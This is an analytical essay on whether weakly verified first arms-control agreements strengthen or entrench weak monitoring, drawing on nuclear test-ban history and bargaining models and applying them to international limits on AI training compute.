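# Do Weakly Verified First Agreements Lead to Stronger Monitoring or Lock In Weak Monitoring?

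## What is a weakly verified first agreement, and what would count as strengthening it?

In an arms control agreement, states accept limits on weapons or other dangerous technology. States have often signed these agreements before they had a good way to check whether the others were complying. The first American and Soviet missile treaties relied on satellites and other remote sensors, and the 1972 ban on biological weapons has never had inspectors. States may also have to decide whether to sign an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) before they can check compliance well. Some people who study these agreements hold that even a poorly checked one creates institutions, habits and experts that lead to better checking. Others hold that it makes poor checking permanent, gives violators cover and makes them look respectable.

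### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to know whether a child has brushed their teeth. The parent monitors by feeling whether the toothbrush is wet, and verifies by deciding whether a wet toothbrush is enough evidence of brushing.

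For states, deciding whether a party has complied is a political judgment. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service guide for members of the US Congress, explains that the information nearly always has gaps and that the treaty's wording may not settle which activities break it. DeSutter (2009), who ran the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, warned that the most intrusive inspections do little good if policymakers cannot decide what the rules prohibit. Some writers on AI use "verification" more broadly, including Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), who count reporting and monitoring as part of it in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The narrow sense is more useful for judging whether an agreement has improved, because a state can gain inspectors and still be unwilling to declare a violation.

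An agreement is weakly verified if a serious violation would probably go undetected for long enough to matter. By contrast, American officials have called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) similarly ask for early and reliable warning in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Whether verification is weak therefore depends on what the agreement limits as well as on the monitors, since a satellite that is adequate for one rule can be nearly useless for another.

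### Five levels of checking

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) surveys the methods states have used to verify nuclear arms control. They fall into a rough order by how much access they require: a bare promise, self-reporting, national technical means, routine inspection of declared sites, and inspection of undeclared sites. We can see what each adds by applying them to a limit on the size of AI training runs.

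Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialised chips, often thousands of chips for months. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Rules would use size as a stand-in for danger because, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write a rule that bans dangerous AI itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the race towards superhuman AI. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make training above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal. That ceiling is low, since the largest models of 2024 had already used about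 10²⁵. Suppose that two rival states adopt it.

Under a bare promise, neither state has to give the other any information, and a cheat could hide the chips, the building and the training run. Rival intelligence services would still be watching, but the promise would not help them see more. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States and Russia would run their satellites and radars with or without a treaty.

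Under self-reporting, each state declares its data centres, the chips in them and its larger training runs. A state can cheat by leaving a site off the list or understating a run. Baker sees value even in false reports, because they commit the state to details that others can check. Syria, for example, told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The agency noted the mismatch in the report where it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

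National technical means are a state's own remote sensors, such as satellites, radar and seismometers, used to watch other states. A treaty can make them work better by forbidding the parties to jam or obstruct them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite images reliably reveal data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that level, the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building.

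Whether that is good enough depends on the ceiling. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated peak, then 10,000 chips would reach a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 1,000 chips would reach it in about a month. A cheat could therefore break the limit at a site too small for satellites to pick out. Other proposals set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 10,000 such chips would need about eight years to reach. Satellites would be far more useful for checking that ceiling, but still not sufficient against a state that works to hide its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they note that the largest would be hard to conceal and that intelligence agencies may see more than researchers using public sources. Even with better cameras, outside observation shows that a data centre exists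 but gives little idea of what its chips are computing, so Harack and colleagues think it is of limited use for checking compliance with rules about computation.

In routine inspections, foreign or international inspectors visit the sites that a state has declared. They can count chips and check serial numbers against the inventory, but they cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a forbidden model or running an old one for customers. Wasil and colleagues think that detecting an illegal run would probably require chips that keep logs of their own activity. States may resist this, since a log that proves compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit (the transparency-security trade-off). The tools are also immature. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if adopted today and verifiable after five years of serious effort.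 Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge that staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round devices built into or attached to the chips until researchers make substantial progress on them. Until then, a state could disguise a forbidden run as permitted work at a declared site, or carry it out without disguise at an undeclared one.

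Inspection of undeclared sites closes part of that gap. A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a suspected site, whether or not the state has declared it, and the strongest nuclear agreements allow inspectors to go almost anywhere in a country. A state that cheats can still hide, mainly by giving inspectors no reason for suspicion, since they need a tip, an odd power bill or a satellite image to pick one building out of many thousands. States may also refuse access to sensitive military data centres, a difficulty that Barnett (2026) raises in *The Closing Window*. A visit can also come too late, because a model is easy to copy once it has been trained, and Barnett doubts that any state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

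These levels do not rank verification from worst to best. Calogero, Goldberger and colleagues, in their *Introduction* to the problems of treaty verification, call the usefulness of on-site inspection "vastly overrated". The record on nuclear testing gives them some support: a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for explosions, and Baker knows of no major failure by it, although the treaty that would allow on-site inspections has never entered into force. But limits on AI depend more heavily on access, because a training run leaves no trace comparable to the shock waves that a nuclear explosion sends across borders.

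### Strengthening, lock-in and decay

A weakly verified agreement is strengthened if monitors are later allowed to see more or go to more places, or if they would detect a violation sooner. In the training example, giving inspectors the right to read chip logs, letting them enter undeclared buildings or reducing the notice they must give would each count as strengthening.

Lock-in is weak monitoring that persists because the first agreement made stronger monitoring harder to obtain. Monitoring may also stay weak for decades because nobody has invented anything better or because the parties never wanted to be watched, and in those cases the first agreement is not the cause. Showing lock-in therefore requires identifying something the agreement did to impede stronger monitoring, such as giving reluctant states a text to cite when they refuse it.

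Decay means that monitoring shrinks or the agreement ends. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 December 2009, and its successor, New START, entered into force on 5 February 2011. During the fourteen months between them, the satellites kept working, but neither side had the right to send inspectors because that right existed only under a treaty.

Monitoring can also decay while the agreement's full text remains in force. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in somewhere between about seven months and two years. Inspectors could keep visiting the same data centres on the same schedule while the dangerous work moved to clusters too small for the agreement to cover.

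Strengthening monitoring is different from deepening what the parties have promised, and commitments can deepen while monitoring stays the same or gets lighter. New START aimed for fewer weapons than earlier treaties, yet the Obama administration described its inspections as simpler and cheaper than START's. Admiral Mullen, then the top US military officer, still called the new system more effective, citing faster exchanges of data. Monitoring can also get stronger while commitments stay the same, as happened with nuclear safeguards, the system for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons. After the discovery that Iraq had come close to a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly widened the inspectors' powers but left the underlying promise unchanged. For AI, a deeper commitment can make monitoring harder. If a ceiling were lowered from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, for example,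 smaller and less visible sites could violate it.

### Why sequence does not prove cause

According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed weaker ones. Inspectors covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers accepted inspection of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted it for long-range ones. Baker concludes that states should build a limited system for AI early, so that they can close its gaps quickly once there is political will.

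The pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from tracing successes backwards, which leaves out weak agreements that never grew, such as the biological weapons ban. States also have to start somewhere, so almost any strong system will have a weaker one before it. And the strong agreement may have come anyway, through better relations between rivals, a change of leader or a new invention. Harack and colleagues say new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. If those methods were the main cause, the earlier treaties may deserve little of the credit, though they may have been the reason somebody paid for the methods.

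A weak agreement can be compared with what would have happened if states had made no agreement, or had held out for a better one. DeSutter's article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) gives two reasons to doubt that a weak agreement is better than none: a state that wrongly believes a threat has gone is unlikely to develop other defences against it, and rules that nobody can check may tempt a party to cheat. On holding out for a better agreement, Barnett argues that delay does great harm in the case of AI, because chips spread and algorithms improve while governments wait, and some of those changes are almost impossible to reverse. This supports acting early, but it does not show that a weak agreement is the right early step.

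The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose that a strong agreement is worth 10 to a state, a weak one 1 and no agreement 0. If a weak agreement has a 20 per cent chance of growing into a strong one, signing it is worth 2.8 on average, which is much better than no agreement. But if holding out has a 30 per cent chance of producing the strong agreement directly, waiting is worth 3, slightly more than signing. If the chance of growth is also 30 per cent, signing is worth 3.7 and is the better choice. These numbers are invented and ignore losses from delay, but they show why it matters whether signing raises the chance of strong monitoring later, as believers in first steps think, or lowers it, as believers in lock-in think.

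Because we cannot rerun history, the best substitute is to record the same five facts about every case: what monitors could see at first, what changed, how many years the change took, what triggered it, and what cheating occurred in the meantime.

It is hard to establish how weak an agreement's monitoring was at the start. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cautions in a study of verification that the subject is bound up with secret intelligence and that most people will never be able to judge for themselves what the technology can do. To count as strengthening, a change must be in the monitoring, and any change in the limits should be recorded separately. The number of years the change took matters because a delay that was tolerable for missiles might be ruinous for a technology that changes every few months. What triggered the change is the best clue to whether the agreement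 helped cause it. If the pressure came from inspectors and scientists the agreement employed, the agreement probably helped, whereas if it came from a war or a new government, the agreement may have helped very little. Any count of violations is a minimum, because weak monitoring lets violations stay hidden.

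## Why might a weak agreement make stronger monitoring more likely?

Supporters of early agreements can point to five ways poor monitoring might improve. The agreement may create an organisation whose staff push to do more. It may give monitors legal powers that later negotiators can extend, or make a state that refuses inspection look guilty. Rivals may learn that they can trust each other, and experts may find better methods because the agreement gives them work. Each way depends on assumptions that can fail. The claim about experts is the easiest to check, because seismologists worked for almost forty years on how to monitor a nuclear test ban before governments wrote their network into a treaty.

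### An organisation with staff and a budget

If an agreement creates a permanent organisation, monitoring becomes its staff's full-time job. They will learn which activities they cannot observe, keep records that outlast any one government, and have proposals ready when governments become willing to act. This depends on member states continuing to pay when relations worsen, and on staff having more to gain from checking thoroughly than from avoiding trouble with the members they check.

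Some international organisations grow, but having staff and a budget does not guarantee it. In *When Knowledge Is Power*, the political scientist Ernst Haas (1991) describes how the World Bank moved from rebuilding Europe in 1945 to promoting industry in poorer countries by 1955 and eliminating poverty by 1975, while its presidents gained more freedom to lead. Other organisations stagnate because their members stop agreeing on what the organisation is for, which Haas calls "turbulent nongrowth". He thinks UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, was always in that condition, and that the UN's work on collective security fell into it after a promising start. None of his examples is a weapons inspectorate, and he offers his categories as a typology rather than a theory.

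The organisation behind the nuclear test ban is a closer comparison. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna that November. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists the commission's main tasks as building a worldwide verification system and promoting ratification. The commission certified the first of 337 planned monitoring facilities in 2000 and had certified 303 by November 2021, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic monitoring institute by three of its scientists, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. The commission built most of the system without the treaty being in force, but it was following a design that negotiators had already agreed. Its success shows that a standing body can finish a strong monitoring system,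 which is easier than persuading states to enlarge a weak one.

### Powers and precedents

An agreement may also give monitors a small legal power that is easier to extend than to create. Once a country has passed a law admitting foreign inspectors and its officials have escorted a few of them, negotiators can argue about how many visits to allow instead of whether to allow any. Baker wants the limited first system he proposes for AI to have flexible legal powers and methods that would work at a larger scale, so that states would face fewer legal and cultural barriers when they wanted more monitoring.

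This works only if the first agreement contains some right of access, and states may choose a first agreement because it needs none. That happened with nuclear testing. From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all tests, and the hardest part was monitoring underground explosions. The radioactive debris from a deep test stays buried, so monitors must rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious events on Soviet territory, but the Soviets feared that inspectors would be spies.

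By early 1963 the two sides were fairly close on monitoring. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that Khrushchev would accept two or three inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections, down from the twenty the Americans had sought in 1961, and his negotiators thought seven stations might be enough. The two sides agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal instead of compromising on these numbers.

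The resulting treaty, the Partial Test Ban of 1963, has five short articles and does not mention verification, because the parties assumed that national technical means would be enough. The Soviet offer of inspections therefore never became a precedent. Governments briefly returned to the subject in the late 1970s, but otherwise put off work on inspections and monitoring stations inside each other's territory until 1994. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited the size of underground explosions, lacked an adequate verification protocol until 1990.

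### Norms that make refusal look suspicious

If most states accept inspection as normal, a state that refuses may look as though it has something to hide. A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely refuse. Suppose a state is equally likely to be honest or cheating, and that 40 per cent of honest states and 80 per cent of cheats would turn inspectors away. A refusal then lowers the chance that the state is honest from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. If a norm of openness cut refusals by honest states to 5 per cent, and cheats refused as often as before, a refusal would lower that chance to about 6 per cent.

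Honest states often have good reasons to refuse inspections. In 1962, Soviet negotiators rejected a draft treaty on the grounds that the West could use inspections for espionage, and a state with no intention of cheating might have objected for the same reason. A weak agreement does little to change this if it provides for no access, because states do not get used to granting it.

A norm against doing something is also different from a norm in favour of being checked, since a government can stop nuclear testing without ever letting an inspector in. Ringdal and colleagues credit the 1996 treaty with establishing an international norm against nuclear testing, after more than 2,000 tests in the decades before it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since then, and none of them has signed the treaty. Norway went further than not testing. In 1999 its parliament said the country should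 act as if the treaty were in force, and all six monitoring stations on its territory were certified by 2013. But Norway was already a keen supporter, and the norm would have to change what reluctant states do to make much difference.

### Learning whether to trust the other side

Rivals may be more willing to open up to each other after some years of successful cooperation. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) analyses a mathematical model of how this could work. Two partners in a long relationship jointly decide how much is at stake, and each decides separately whether to keep cooperating or betray the other. Neither knows at first whether the other would rather cooperate. They start with low stakes, so that a betrayal would do little harm, and raise them as the relationship survives.

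Watson shows that this is an equilibrium, meaning that neither partner could do better by changing course alone. It is also the only equilibrium that passes a demanding test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate their plan along the way. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), he finds that partners can sometimes learn quickly whether to trust each other, but they learn more slowly in the equilibrium that passes the renegotiation test. States can reopen almost any treaty, so the slower process probably describes them better.

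The stakes cannot rise too fast, or an untrustworthy partner will simply wait for a bigger prize. Suppose that a cheat's gain from betrayal is proportional to the stakes, and that it values a gain next year at 80 per cent of the same gain now. If the stakes double every year, waiting a year is worth 1.6 times as much as betraying today, so the cheat behaves well and nobody learns anything. If they grow by 10 per cent a year, waiting is worth only 0.88 times as much and the cheat shows itself at once. (This leaves out whatever the cheat gains from cooperating in the meantime.)

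Applying the idea to arms control raises a harder problem. A business partner who has lost money to a cheat will usually find out, but under a weakly verified agreement a state may not know that its rival has broken the rules. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the probability at the start that a state is honest, and *d* the probability that monitors catch a cheating state in any one year. A cheat escapes for one year with probability 1 − *d* and for *n* years running with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. After *n* years in which monitors find nothing, the probability that the state is honest is:

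*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ)

The formula assumes that an honest state never breaks the rules, that monitors never falsely accuse an honest state, and that a cheating state breaks the rules every year from the start. It also assumes that the chance of detection is known, stays the same, and does not depend on what happened in earlier years.

Suppose the other side is initially as likely to be honest as to be cheating. If monitors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat each year, five clean years raise the probability that it is honest to about 97 per cent. If they have a 5 per cent chance, five clean years raise it only to about 56 per cent, and reaching 97 per cent takes about 68 years. Five clean years under weak monitoring are therefore little evidence of honesty, because a cheat would probably have a clean record too.

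The result gets worse if some cheats behave well at first. The table gives confidence after five clean years, again starting from 50 per cent.

| What cheats do in the first five years | 5% yearly chance of detection | 50% yearly chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All violate every year | 56% | 97% |
| Half violate every year, half comply | 53% | 66% |
| All comply | 50% | 50% |

Even perfect monitoring would bring confidence to only 67 per cent in the middle case, because inspectors cannot find a violation that has not happened yet or tell whether a party intends one. Good monitoring still helps against a party that waits to cheat, because that party has to worry about getting caught later.

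The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 shows how little one country can learn from another's clean record. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated, with no agreed system for checking on each other. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began its most extensive test series so far. Richards and Zavales think it had obviously been preparing for some time, and an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviets had done much of the research during the pause. Preparing for tests did not break a promise to stop testing, so almost three years of compliance had given the Americans little warning.

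Baker also points out that weak monitoring gives states more reason to cheat before others do. A government that signed in good faith may therefore decide to cheat later because it cannot see what its rival is doing.

More usefully, states can learn from a limited agreement whether monitoring is tolerable. Baker expects low-stakes experience to ease worries about cost, secrecy and security. A host government knows how long the inspectors stayed, what they asked to see and how much work they interrupted, although it may not know what they learned in secret. Such experience requires monitoring on the host's territory, so a bare promise or a treaty that relies on satellites would not provide it.

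### Did the Partial Test Ban create its own experts?

An agreement can also build up a group of scientists, inspectors and officials whose work is verification. They may invent better methods and then press governments to use them. This can happen only if the agreement generates work that nobody would otherwise have paid for, experts from rival states can agree with one another, and governments listen to them.

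Experts found it hard to agree at first. Delegations to the Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva in July 1958, had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that detecting and identifying 90 per cent of explosions of one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) or more would take about 650 stations. The conference recommended a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, with less ability to detect small explosions. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth found that Soviet and American scientists of the time disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and how to interpret data.

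Experts also gave reasons not to sign. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number was about zero.

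These doubts did lead to more money for seismology. In March 1959, a government panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended that the United States spend about $18 million a year on improving the field, some 25 times its existing national funding. The government provided the money, mostly through a military research programme called Project Vela. In 1960 it also began giving standard seismographs to stations around the world. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the Americans presented this network to the host countries as an advance in basic science and did not tell them its full surveillance purpose. They installed the first instrument in 1961 and had 52 in place by 1962.

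All of this came before the Partial Test Ban. The negotiations first brought the seismologists together, and the difficulty of monitoring a full ban first got them funded. Even without a treaty, the Americans would have wanted to know about Soviet underground tests, so some of the research would probably have happened anyway.

The 1963 test ban helped seismologists improve monitoring. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made better monitoring one of their four conditions for supporting the ban, which guaranteed political support for the research. The treaty also pushed tests underground, which gave seismologists an enormous amount of data. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that the great improvements came from monitoring these explosions rather than from the earlier negotiations. The National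 Academies, which advise the US government on science, put American spending on monitoring seismology before 1970 at $202 million.

But the data came from tests that the treaty still allowed. Had the parties also banned underground tests in 1963 and kept to the ban, seismologists would have had far fewer explosions to learn from. It is also doubtful that the Partial Test Ban counts as weakly verified, because the parties mostly banned tests they could already detect. *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), also from the National Academies, describes how the United States could watch for forbidden tests with satellites, radiation detectors and several kinds of sound sensor. A Pentagon panel in 1962 judged detection adequate for explosions in the atmosphere and the oceans, though not in space or inland waters. The case is therefore better evidence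 about whether experts keep working on what a treaty leaves out than about whether poor checking of its rules improves.

Seismologists quickly solved much of the underground problem. An explosion and an earthquake can send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, but the earthquake will usually send much stronger waves along the surface. Researchers reported in 1963 that most earthquakes they had studied produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from explosions of the same apparent size. The new seismographs let seismologists use this difference worldwide for events of magnitude 4.5 and above. About 90 per cent of these events were clearly earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and seismologists could identify the rest by comparing the waves.

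In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the Americans wanted, although the network would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia. The Norwegian array opened around 1970 with American funding. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, says that researchers compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had registered every test.

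If poor monitoring had been the main obstacle, a comprehensive ban could have followed around 1970, but governments did not agree on one until 1996. A seismologist interviewed in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* took part in at least five congressional hearings after the early 1980s and met resistance from people who believed seismology could not detect the tests. In a seminar at Princeton University (2026), Richards was still lecturing on policymakers who reject a firm technical conclusion.

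### The Group of Scientific Experts

The community gained a permanent international forum only in 1976. In 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left a meeting of experts in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. Rodolfo Console, who took part himself, describes in *The GSE Story* (2025) how they proposed a standing group with a clear mandate. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, then the main forum for multilateral arms talks, established the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976, and the group first met that August. The Partial Test Ban was thirteen years old by then and had no organisation of its own that could have founded such a group.

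The Group's task was to work out how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. It did not have to decide whether monitoring was good enough for a treaty, a political question that had caused a lot of trouble for the experts of 1958. Its large trials mostly used data from natural earthquakes, which a country can share without revealing anything about its weapons. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War could therefore work together for years while their governments were far from agreement.

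In the first trial, in 1984, stations sent short summaries of the signals they had recorded, mainly over the telecommunications system used by weather services. According to its report to the Conference on Disarmament, the Group agreed in 1987 on a second trial, which it ran in 1991. This time stations also sent the recorded waveforms, which contain far more information, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. Capacity had grown from about 80 bits a second by telex in the 1970s to 3.1 megabytes a day.

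The third trial was close to a working version of the final system. The 1994 plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations linked to a single prototype data centre in Arlington. The centre ran from January 1995 to February 2000. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre's analysts listed 99,212 events in their bulletins.

Negotiations for a comprehensive ban had meanwhile begun in January 1994 and produced a treaty text in 1996. The treaty's monitoring network has 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request. The total of 170 is about what the experts had recommended in 1958, but the instruments are far better. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 primary stations alone to perform better than planners in 1960 hoped all 170 would. They put the detection limit for Eurasia and North America at about magnitude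 3.25, compared with 4.75 in the American proposal of 1960. Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times larger, so the new limit is about 30 times more sensitive.

Ringdal and colleagues say that the negotiators drew heavily on the Group's results and its members' expertise. The network also detects sound waves in the air and oceans and samples the air for radioactive particles, and Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most advanced of the four technologies, largely because of the Group. He was hardly neutral, having been its scientific secretary for all twenty years, and seismology had also received decades of American military funding. But it is easy to believe that the negotiators relied heavily on the Group's work, because the Group was testing a working network while they were still negotiating, and the treaty's network looks very much like it. Many of the Group's members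 later worked for the new organisation in Vienna or represented their countries there.

The treaty became possible because of a political opening after the Cold War, which the Group did not create. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990. The Group's experts provided a tested design, which probably helps explain why the negotiations took less than three years. Without a political opening, the same kind of work can fail to produce stronger monitoring. Experts also studied how to verify the ban on biological weapons, but no inspections followed.

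Even the test-ban experts have only partly succeeded. The 1996 treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and in June 2026 the treaty's organisation in Vienna still described its job as preparing for that day (CTBTO 2026). *Unfinished Business*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles. Better sensors could not settle the whole argument in the United States because, as former American arms control official Pierce Corden notes, the Senate also had to consider whether American warheads would stay reliable without tests.

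The monitoring network is already running, and it detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty leaves member states to decide whether an event was a violation, and they cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspicious explosion until the treaty enters into force. Scientists could build most of the sensors while they waited for ratification because countries were willing to host them, but a government that would rather keep inspectors out still has to grant them the right to enter.

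## Why might a weak agreement keep monitoring weak?

People who fear lock-in suggest several ways a weak agreement could hinder stronger monitoring. Signing may reduce the political pressure for better checks, and improving them later may require the consent of states that benefit from weak ones. Firms and government agencies may adapt to the existing rules. The first members may also limit how strict the agreement can become.

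### Pressure and consent

Governments often sign treaties under pressure from voters, allies or a recent scare. A weak agreement may satisfy the public without solving the monitoring problem. The Partial Test Ban is an example. Much of the public alarm over nuclear testing was about radioactive fallout, and moving the tests underground greatly reduced the fallout. Work on inspections then stalled, while the United States kept funding seismology. Signing the treaty may therefore have reduced demand for inspectors more than demand for better instruments.

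Signing a weak agreement can also use up the bargaining power of states that want inspections. Before signing, they can withhold something the reluctant state wants, such as limits on their own weapons. Once the agreement is in force, the reluctant state already has those limits and can refuse inspections without losing them, unless the others are willing to threaten to leave.

The rules for changing an agreement can make weak monitoring even harder to fix. Suppose an agreement has 100 members, and each has a 95 per cent chance of accepting stronger inspections, independently of the others. The change is almost certain to pass if it needs the consent of two-thirds of the members, but has only about a 0.6 per cent chance if it needs everyone's. Consensus rules have made change difficult in the talks on biological weapons, where one government can block the rest. Some treaties let willing members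 adopt stronger rules by themselves, but the states that most need monitoring are then likely to stay out.

### Path dependence

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Paul Pierson, 2000) gives the general theory behind lock-in. It uses "path dependence" narrowly, for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely because switching to an alternative gets harder.

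His illustration is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Early draws affect the final mix much more than later ones. Drawing red first raises the expected final share of red from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, while drawing red when the urn holds 50 of each colour raises it only to about 50.5 per cent.

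Pierson takes four conditions that produce this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, all of which could apply to monitoring. Satellites cost a lot to set up and much less to keep using. Analysts get better at reading images with practice. A method becomes more useful when other states use it, because they can compare results. And a government that expects nobody to accept inspectors has little reason to prepare its own sites for them.

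Firms adapt to the rules that govern them. Pierson cites the economic historian Douglass North's observation that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Similarly, a firm that never expects inspectors may put secret work and permitted work in the same building, which would make later inspections more expensive and more revealing.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that avoidable mistakes of this kind are common. If investors can see that one technology will be better in the long run, they have a reason to back it early, even if it does badly at first. Pierson answers that this works much less well in politics. Nobody can patent a better institution and profit from it, politicians have shorter time horizons than investors, and political institutions generally favour the status quo. Short horizons seem to be a particular problem for treaties, since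 a government that spends years pressing for inspections may have left office before they begin.

Pierson was not writing about arms control, however, and his theory applies to strong monitoring as well as weak. A state that starts with inspectors will train escorts, write procedures and get used to the visits, which makes strong monitoring harder to abandon. Monitoring can also improve under path dependence. States that begin with satellites should go on to build better ones, just as seismologists built better networks after 1963. The theory gives more reason to doubt that they will switch to a different method, such as on-site inspection.

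### Do the first members set a ceiling?

Many international organisations start with a few members and grow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that founders can get more cooperation by growing gradually if they admit states in order of how keen they are to cooperate, keenest first. Their argument depends on voting, and a small example shows how it could apply to inspections.

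Suppose eleven states are numbered by how strict they want inspections to be, from state 1, which wants the strictest, to state 11, which wants the loosest. Suppose also that any change to the rules needs a two-thirds majority, as Downs and colleagues assume. If all eleven join at the start, with no inspections in place, they need eight votes to introduce any. States 1 to 8 can agree on the level that state 8 wants, but nothing stricter, because the seven states that want more lack an eighth vote.

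Now suppose that states 1 to 5 start alone. They need four votes, so they can adopt the stricter level that state 4 wants, and they then admit the other states one at a time. Even after all eleven have joined, only states 5 to 11 want looser inspections, and their seven votes are not enough to get them. The same states with the same voting rule end up at state 4's level or at state 8's, depending on who joined first. (This assumes that the latecomers would rather accept strict inspections than stay out, and that nobody changes their mind.)

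Downs and colleagues test their argument on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements. They conclude that large organisations tend to become deeper, meaning that their members cooperate more, if they started small than if they started with many members. The European Community began with six states willing to integrate further than their neighbours. But founders this keen might have integrated just as far regardless of the order in which other states joined. The depth of a commitment is also different from how strongly it is monitored.

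Starting small also works only if the reluctant states can be left until later. In arms control, the reluctant state is often the rival whose weapons the others fear, so an agreement without it would be of little use. In agreements between only the United States and the Soviet Union, every change needed both countries to agree from the beginning.

Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replies that admitting reluctant states weakens an agreement only if all members must adopt the same policy. He models a treaty to cut pollution in which each member can have its own limit. In one example, four countries would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four lowers the world total to about 3.5 units. Including the fifth lowers it to about 2.2, because that country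 cuts its own pollution by a third and three of the others accept deeper cuts in return.

His result depends partly on a rule that no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts it, which stops the fifth country from staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. The model also gives some support to the worry about lost bargaining power. In it, countries that benefit from the existing situation sign only if they get easier terms. If the existing situation is a weak agreement, the states that like it should be able to demand more for giving it up.

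Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, also find the trade-off, using a model that does not assume it. In their model, a very powerful leading state gathers a small group that contributes a lot, while a less dominant one gathers a larger group that contributes less. But the leading state demands the same level of effort from every member, which is close to the assumption that Gilligan rejects.

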